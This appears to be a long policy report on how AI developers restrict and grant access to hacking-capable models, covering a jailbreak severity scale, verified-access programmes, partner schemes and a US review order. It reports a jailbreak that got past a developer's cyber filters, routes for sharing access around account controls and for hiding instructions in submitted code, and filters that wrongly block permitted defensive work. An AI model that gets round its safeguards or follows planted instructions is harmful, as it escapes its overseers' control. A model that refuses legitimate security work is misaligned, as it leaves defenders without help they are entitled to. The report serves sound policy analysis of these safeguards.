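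Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the filters from before and after the change. Anthropic wrote that the researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeated this verdict, relying on Anthropic's account. The verdict came without numbers or a description of the tests, so it is weaker evidence than a published evaluation would be. If it is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the filters that Amazon had bypassed, which fits Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor.

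### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The disagreement over Amazon's report was partly about how much one jailbreak matters, which developers and governments had no shared way to measure. Anthropic proposed a shared measure on 30 June and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

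The proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the jailbreak needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of it. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work and remains secret gets zero.

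The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

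Capability gain therefore decides the hardest cases. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this rule, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

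As freely available models improve, the same jailbreak is rated less severe on the scale, even if attackers can do more damage than before. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to repair its filter, who needs to know how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. A government worried about the total danger might want a different measure.

By September, Anthropic was applying the scale to its own products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak in that model, in Fable 5 or in Opus 5. It is unclear whether the company's partners have adopted the scale. The scale cannot settle a dispute between a developer and a government until both use it.

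### Wrongly blocked requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. It also covers biology and other subjects besides hacking, and averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security. CovertSwarm objected that for people who do security work, the sessions in that 5% are their job.

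Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to the subject of security rather than to signs of bad intent. Anthropic's launch announcement partly supports this, because it described a transfer whenever the classifiers detect a request "related to cybersecurity". The later list of categories puts incident response under benign use, so the transfers Lee described were errors by Anthropic's own standard.

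Other researchers complained that simple code analysis set off the filters, according to Developpez.com's *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. The article attributes this to keyword filters, which does not match the two-stage system Anthropic describes, but a user who sees only the block could easily assume that keywords triggered it. By contrast, experts quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* warned that the safeguards might not be enough.

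Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration and accepted it in order to release the model's other abilities sooner. In its billing rules, the company indirectly admits that its hacking filter has a higher false-positive rate than some of its other filters. It charges some customers for requests that the biology filter blocks before any answer appears, because its false-positive rates are lowest in biology and two other areas. Hacking is not one of those areas, and the company does not charge for hacking requests blocked at that stage.

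Anthropic has since narrowed the filters in steps, starting with biology. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a change in August cut blocks by about 85%, though work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. In September, Fable 5.1 began to allow all users to search source code for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute programs. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while an attacker often has only the binary. The distinction is therefore a sensible proxy for intent, but it fails for open-source software because attackers can read that source code too.

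To check the effect, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Its filters caught essentially all of a separate set of harmful examples. The first test depends on the language model's judgement of which sessions are defensive, which is subject to the same ambiguity as the filter's.

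*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early testing, total blocks fell by about a further 55% from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, and hacking blocks by about 60%. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. They still block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Even if the original filter in the illustrative example made 60% fewer blocks and still caught 99 malicious requests, those would make up only about 0.5% of everything it blocked.

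### A line that moves with the user

OpenAI can change the base rate by treating some accounts differently. For example, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses more requests from accounts flagged as high-risk.

Suppose that 1 in 100 requests from flagged accounts is malicious, instead of 1 in 10,000. Out of 10,000 such requests, the illustrative filter stops 99 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly blocks 495 others, so about 17% of its blocks are correct. OpenAI can then apply a wide margin to these accounts without imposing it on everyone.

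OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, which would mean that the filter itself is better, not just that its margin is different. OpenAI's safety overview gives no false-positive rate to compare with Anthropic's figures. The method also depends on flagging the right accounts. People who test systems for weaknesses can look a lot like attackers, and if OpenAI flags them, it would apply stricter limits to people it wants to help, unless they can show who they are.

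## How users prove who they are to get fewer restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic both let people who do security work apply for fewer restrictions. Each company checks the applicant, relaxes some of its safeguards for the approved account, and keeps monitoring it. Demand for this access grew as the filters spread, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

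### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and a small partnership scheme for organisations. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The company wanted to select people by objective criteria, such as verified identity, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. It now calls the programme Daybreak Access.

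An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before the identity check, they turn on a setting that, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, protects against account takeover. The setting disables passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. The applicant registers at least two other ways of signing in, including a physical security key (a small device that connects to a computer or phone). They then verify their identity and choose the key they will use for Daybreak. OpenAI warns that completing these steps does not guarantee approval.

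Security keys resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering their login details on a fake website. When the user signs in, the site sends a random challenge, and the key uses a secret that never leaves the device to sign both the challenge and the site's address. A fake site has a different address, so any signature it collects won't work on the real one. OpenAI requires a key that nobody can copy to another device, so it does not accept a passkey (a login secret that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager.

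OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation submits a form, and the verification company Persona emails the organisation's contact a request to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then assesses the organisation's eligibility and suitability, and confirms which users, models and workspaces it has approved.

Each Daybreak setting is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to turn it on for particular staff or an internal project. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must also switch it on themselves before making a request. Everyone else in the organisation keeps the standard safeguards.

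Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not sell or share their access, or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI monitors use, and approval does not exempt a customer from having its data stored. Some requests still fail after approval because a filter blocks them or the model refuses.

Individuals lose their access if they turn off the account protection or no longer have a suitable key. To regain it, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply. If someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the reason for it.

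### The three levels of May 2026

On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access and compared the responses at each level to two requests. The first request was for a demonstration attack on a published flaw in a web-programming toolkit. The second was to try the attack on a live system.

| Level | Intended work | Demonstration attack | Attack on a live system |
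|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard safeguards | General use | Refuses, or offers defensive help such as a scanner | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Code review, malware analysis, checking reported flaws and patches | Writes it, with a vulnerable server to test it on | Refuses, and offers to check whether the user's own systems are exposed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised break-in tests and controlled validation | No example given | Prepares it, and tests it successfully on a local copy |

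The middle level suits a defender who wants to check whether a patch works, since that takes only a local copy of the software. But code that breaks into a local copy may also break into a live system running the same software, so OpenAI relies on the user to run it only on the local copy. The top level removes that restriction but requires stronger verification and tighter account controls. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking.

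### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and Astra

On 10 August, OpenAI replaced the two upper levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, while Red adds models trained specifically for hacking tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each answered a set of advanced requests, such as joining several exploits together or getting past a login check:

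| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Passing the identity check to get Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of work, because Blue removes the filters around Sol but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. The test covered only advanced requests, though, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, its main purpose.

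The approvals a user needs also depend on the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, with general release due within days. At the end of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, kept its standard safeguards unless the user had Red. For the original Astra, OpenAI had made an exception for Blue users inside organisations that also held Red approval. Users need a further approval on top of Red for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and by default its programming interface accepts requests only from network addresses listed in advance.

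Individuals cannot apply for Red, although a few may have it as an exception. An independent researcher who proves their identity and registers a hardware key can therefore still be subject to the standard filters on OpenAI's strongest model.

US public bodies have an easier route. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promises Blue to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body at half the commercial price. They can also request Red, but at full price.

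### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme originally had a single level, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. In an approval email from 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one customer that it would no longer by default block basic penetration testing, red teaming (staging an attack to test defences) or bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward). The approval covered one organisation's account, and the team had to apply separately for any other account it used.

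In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to extend the programme to Mythos-class models. It did so on 6 October with Mythos 5.1, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme now includes Mythos 5.2 and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
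|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target |

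Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing don't need a new review to move to that tier for the models they already use.

Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify with, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme and provide certifications, published research or a redacted test report. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

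Anthropic also sets security requirements for its customers. Defense Access requires a second login step as well as a password, and organisations must replace API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network connections. Organisations attest that they have these measures in place.

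Anthropic lets individuals with Defense Access use Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for hacking, but only for defensive tasks. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for individuals only on less capable models. Anthropic's approach gives individual defenders more access, but it depends on filters that can tell checking an exploit from writing one.

Security firms need separate approval to use Claude for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only a finished report or patch. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that show customers only the model's output, but not yet for products that let customers instruct the model.

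To join the programme, an organisation must let Anthropic store its data and have people review automated warnings, unless it already has an exemption. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support that human review, so most of its customers cannot join. Google Cloud also sells access to Claude, and its customers go through Anthropic's check. Those who use Google's Agent Platform must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model.

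Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces there lose access to the programme until it complies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### What a check can establish

An identity check shows that a person is who they claim to be, but not whether they work for a particular company, have permission to test a particular system, or intend to use the results honestly. The two programmes test identity and employment much more directly than permission and intent.

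| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks individual applicants; organisations choose their own users | Checks individuals and the person applying for an organisation |
| Employer | Checks the organisation; its administrator decides who gets access | The same, but Red Team users must belong to the team named in the application |
| Authority to test a given system | Trusts the user's promise | Mostly trusts the organisation's confirmation; Specialized applicants must show authority over that type of system |
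| Intent | Judges from the described work and later monitoring | Judges from the described work, any track record and later monitoring |

Permission to attack a system is hard to check because it applies only to that system and may last only a few days. A tester allowed to attack a bank's website may have no permission to attack its payment system, or the same website a week later. Anthropic makes applicants prove that they administer a cloud account by running a command in it before they link it. An AI company could demand similar proof that a user controls a target, but a consultant with a signed contract and no administrator rights could not provide it. OpenAI wrote in May that broader access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether the work is authorised.

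No document proves what a user intends to do. Certifications show skill, which a criminal may also have, and honest employees sometimes turn against their employers. Verifying identity still discourages abuse, because a company can ban a known person more effectively than an anonymous account and can help investigators find that person.

OpenAI's principle of "KYC", or "know your customer", comes from banking. Banks identify each customer, examine the customer's business and look more closely at high-risk customers. Anthropic's tiers similarly require more evidence for riskier work. Banks also monitor accounts after opening them. They can compare a payment with the customer's known income and see where the money goes, whereas an AI company that receives a request to test a server usually can't see who owns the server or what happens to any exploit afterwards. Banks also follow legal rules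 about whom to check and what to report, while OpenAI and Anthropic largely write their own criteria.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows why a company might refuse a stranger and help a verified user who makes the same request. The rule and its figures are illustrative and do not describe either company's policy. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is malicious, *H* the harm if a malicious person gets the answer, and *B* the benefit if a legitimate person gets it. The company should allow the request when the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit:

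*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit against widely used software, and the harm if the user is malicious (*H*) is 1,000,000 times the benefit if the user is honest (*B*). If an anonymous user's chance of being malicious (*p*) is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 100 × *B* and the expected benefit is just under *B*. The company refuses, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 people asking are honest. If a verified user's *p* is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is 0.1 × *B* and the expected benefit is again just under *B*, so the company allows the request. Expected harm equals expected benefit when *p* is about 1 in a million.

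Verification has to make *p* a thousand times smaller to get from the first case to the second. If every honest applicant passes, the check must stop 999 of every 1,000 malicious ones. If half of the honest applicants give up or fail, it must stop 1,999 of every 2,000, because fewer honest users are left to benefit. A burdensome check can therefore weaken the argument for giving access at all.

Less dangerous requests need no verification. If *H* is only 1,000 × *B*, the expected harm from the anonymous user is 0.1 × *B*, so the company can answer. This is roughly why both companies let anyone use their public models for secure code review. Monitoring also reduces *H* if it catches an attacker before they do much damage.

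In practice, *p* is hard to estimate. A company would have to observe tens of millions of requests from verified users, and recognise every malicious one, to know that *p* was 1 in 10 million. Requests are also not independent, since one criminal who passes the check can send thousands. *H*, like a jailbreak's capability gain, also falls as similar models become freely available.

### Objections and replies

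Applicants give up a lot of privacy. They hand over identity documents, and the company may store records of their work, which can include unpatched flaws in an employer's systems. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described Anthropic's programme as access without the usual filters in exchange for closer surveillance. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports Anthropic's statement that it doesn't train its models on identity data. The monitoring system that leaves conversations in a customer's own cloud storage is only for organisations.

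Independent researchers can get into both programmes, but only at the lower level. They may lose work as well as convenience, because a researcher employed by an approved firm can use tools that an equally skilled freelancer cannot. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data.

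Individuals also have little recourse when verification goes wrong. OpenAI admitted that a technical error in its verification process had removed some people's Daybreak Blue access, and asked them to reapply. In a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them wrote that they lost Blue this way after more than a month, that the system found them ineligible when they reapplied, and that support staff could not restore the earlier result. This is one user's account, but it matches OpenAI's published rule that support cannot override a verification decision.

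The companies have tried to make their programmes easier for smaller applicants. Anthropic accepts testing firms without formal accreditation if they have been registered for at least a year, publish information about their services, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for frontline defenders worldwide. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The credits help with the price but do not guarantee approval.

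Applicants outside rich countries face some barriers that better evidence cannot remove. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and under its current rules it cannot approve people elsewhere. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are legitimate, since a state could force even an honest company to hand over an account, but a hospital's security team may still lose access because of where it works. For applicants in eligible countries, some of the evidence is relatively easy to get. Anthropic accepts a national identity card, and a firm can earn a CVE credit by finding and reporting a flaw.

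Verification can also fail if someone else takes over the account of a user who was correctly approved. OpenAI planned to require hardware keys from 1 September, and later gave existing individual users until 1 October. According to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, a login credential that nobody can phish or copy makes it much harder and more expensive to compromise accounts and resell them. Anthropic's short-lived API keys have a similar effect, because a stolen key soon stops working.

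A security key gives less protection against an owner who wants to share, because they can sign in and let someone else use the session, or pass on the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid sharing access, and Anthropic's user limits make a large shared account easier to notice. OpenAI's list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber blocks an outsider who connects directly from elsewhere, but not one who works through the customer's own network.

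## How selected organisations get the most capable models first

Organisations have to apply for Daybreak Access or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A developer can also decide whose software matters most and offer those organisations a restricted model directly, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A trusted partner is an organisation that a developer chooses to receive a restricted model before others.

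Inviting partners affects both sides of the illustrative decision rule. A large, well-known company is less likely than an anonymous user to be malicious, so *p* is low. The benefit, *B*, is unusually high because one repair by Microsoft or Apple protects everyone who installs the update. Invitations can also be quick, since the developer already knows something about the organisations on its list. But an organisation that the developer overlooks has no decision to appeal.

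### Who joined Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 other launch partners. They were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device maker Apple; the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Partners could instruct the model directly, and Anthropic expected them to use it to find flaws in source code, examine compiled programs and carry out penetration tests.

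Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for use of the model. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. By November, the price for Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to OpenSSF and its Alpha-Omega project and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

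On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members are vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on. By this criterion, a small nonprofit that maintains a widely used library could qualify ahead of a larger company whose code nobody else uses.

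Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model, because anyone who broke into a partner's account could use Mythos without the filters that protect a public model. The June announcement did not list these requirements, but Anthropic's later rules for its higher access tiers, such as background checks and limits on outgoing network connections, give some idea of them.

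Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 groups and reported that Anthropic declined to name the additions. SecurityWeek listed some that had named themselves, including the security companies Dragos and Tenable, the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange, and Hitachi. According to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026), the telecoms company BT was the first UK firm to join publicly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Without a full list, outsiders cannot check how consistently Anthropic applied its criterion.

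The US government became more involved over the year in choosing which organisations got access. In April, Anthropic described only discussions with officials about what the model could do. The June expansion followed several weeks of close work with the government, partners and the security industry. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 to Glasswing members "in collaboration with the US government". When the export-control order on that model ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. In August, it was still working with the government to add organisations that protect critical infrastructure. These statements show that officials influenced who got the model, but not whether they approved each organisation separately.

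On 6 October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier of its application-based programme. According to a Korean summary of the change, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), only some vetted US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 until then. If so, partners such as BT and Hitachi may have gone without Anthropic's newest restricted models for months.

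The group's current size is uncertain. The June total of about 200 included organisations that still had to pass the security check, and Anthropic has since added members and may have lost some foreign ones.

### What the partners found

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds within a month, and several told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The table shows the main counts, including later figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

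| Software searched | Flaws found | Who counted or checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' software, by 22 May | More than 10,000 rated high or critical | Anthropic published the combined total |
| Cloudflare's most important systems, by 22 May | 2,000, including 400 rated high or critical | Cloudflare |
| Firefox 150 | 271 | Mozilla, which fixed them |
| Open-source projects, by 2 November | 37,966 possible flaws, 6,009 of them confirmed | Outside security firms, which had checked 6,376 |

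Outsiders could not check the figure of 10,000 when Anthropic published it, because the company and its partners were keeping most of the flaws secret until users could install patches. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, reported that one in five of its findings was serious and that its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested an early version of the model through its own collaboration with Anthropic. The model found 271 security flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for only 22 in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla comparison quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The comparison doesn't show how much searching each model did. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of the flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude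 Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. The official notice for Firefox 150 listed more than 40 CVE entries and credited only three to Claude, so many of the 271 flaws were probably minor, although one entry can cover several flaws. Mozilla's count is still stronger evidence than most because the people who maintain the code accepted the flaws as real and repaired them.

Anthropic searched the open-source projects itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws in them that it rated high or critical severity. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. One real flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so an attacker could have run a fake bank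 site that looked genuine.

By November, the share of checked findings that were real had risen to 94.2%. This includes bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, for example because the affected code is normally unreachable. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched. It had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

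Maintainers have rated the findings as less serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received five reports, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Garrity also found that the totals on Anthropic's dashboard did not match its detailed records. He still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

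A much larger figure appeared in October. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), a blog comment on Anthropic's new access tiers, gives 129,000 verified findings by Glasswing partners and 5,500 from Anthropic's own searches. The 129,000 may include flaws of every severity, so it does not show a thirteenfold rise from May's 10,000. The blogger also points out that verifying a flaw does not fix it.

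### Output-only access

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 beyond its chosen partners, through products that give customers only the model's output. Anthropic's own is Claude Security, which searches a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It initially ran on public models, and customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after launch. They could patch flaws faster than open-source projects because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

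Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now have Mythos 5.2 do the search. As Anthropic described the process in August, it works as follows:

1. An administrator turns on Claude Security for the organisation.
2. A user selects a repository, which is a stored collection of code.
3. Mythos searches the code in the background.
4. The user receives a list of findings. Each has a standard category, a severity rating, a rating of how confident the model is, and a suggested fix.
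5. The user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the repair. This tool runs only the models that the organisation can already use, so the search does not give anyone wider access to Mythos.
6. A person reviews and approves each patch.

Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. The product's maker sets the task, runs the model behind its own interface and gives customers only the intended result, such as a security alert or a list of patches.

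This arrangement lowers the risk because a Claude Security user can choose only which code the model reads, and gets back a report in a fixed form. An attacker with direct access can keep rephrasing a refused request, or build an exploit over many steps. The report also contains no working exploit, and Mythos models most clearly outperform weaker ones at writing exploits.

Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but a customer could still submit somebody else's open-source program, learn where its flaws are and use another model to write the attack. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in the submitted code. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task.

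The restrictions also hinder defenders, who sometimes need an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous in their own network or whether a patch stops the attack. Claude Security's confidence rating may help a team decide what to examine first, but the team cannot ask Mythos to demonstrate the attack or explore how two flaws might combine. An organisation that needs this has to apply for Red Team Access, which is not available to independent researchers.

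Customers of a partner's product also have to trust its maker, which may handle their code and learn of unfixed flaws in it. A break-in at one maker could therefore expose many customers. A customer who receives a clean report cannot easily tell whether the code is safe or the maker gave the model poor instructions. Anthropic has to trust the maker too, because a product that passed a customer's own words straight to Mythos would in effect give that customer direct access. Customers of Claude Security don't have to trust a second company, because Anthropic makes both the product and the model.

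### Who was left out at first

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme's roughly 200 partners would make up 0.1% of it. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so those outside the programme had little time to prepare. Axios observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

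The programme's early rules also limited what partners could tell outsiders. In May, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its rules amid this pressure to let partners share important findings outside the programme. A small company outside the programme can now learn about a danger that a partner has found, but it still cannot use the model to search its own systems.

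Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had too few members from power, water, healthcare and communications. The June expansion added organisations from all four, but a town's water company or a local hospital would rarely meet a test based on 100 million people. They can still benefit indirectly if their software supplier is a partner and they install the supplier's updates. The planned security products would also give them some of the model's help without separate approval for direct access.

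On 8 October, Anthropic's *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. The program offers models, threat research and on-site engineers to defenders of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The engineers may matter most to a utility with no security team of its own. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough, although its partners had found many flaws.

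Volunteer maintainers could apply for access through Claude for Open Source from the start, but many were already short of time. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warned of a "tidal wave" of AI-generated zero-days. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

In August, Anthropic created the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. Grants can pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating searches and repairs in ways other projects can copy, or redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most projects will have to wait for any benefit. Credits cannot pay a volunteer's wages, so they help with the shortage of people only if the model takes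 over enough of the checking and repair work. In October, Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free regular scans with the company's strongest models, but maintainers still have to deal with the results.

Most countries had no organisations in Glasswing. In June, Anthropic said that the new members were based in about 15 countries and that most of them provided critical infrastructure to countries beyond those. It promised to extend the programme's reach much further. The export-control order came ten days later. Since October, foreign organisations have been able to apply for Mythos through the verification programme.

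## How the US government reviews models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the US government a standing role in choosing trusted partners. Section 3 invites developers to let officials examine their strongest models before any outside partner receives them. The arrangement is officially voluntary, but by the end of June critics were calling it involuntary in practice.

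### What section 3 sets up

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to build two things. The first was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's hacking ability. The agencies would also set a threshold on it, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was a framework of agreed procedures for developers who want to take part. Put together, the provisions work roughly like this:

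1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
2. The agencies assess the model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.
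5. The partners get early access, and a wider release can follow. The order sets no date or condition for it.

The order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before its release to partners. Press reports often describe this period as a wait before public release, but the public could wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would get the model on day 44.

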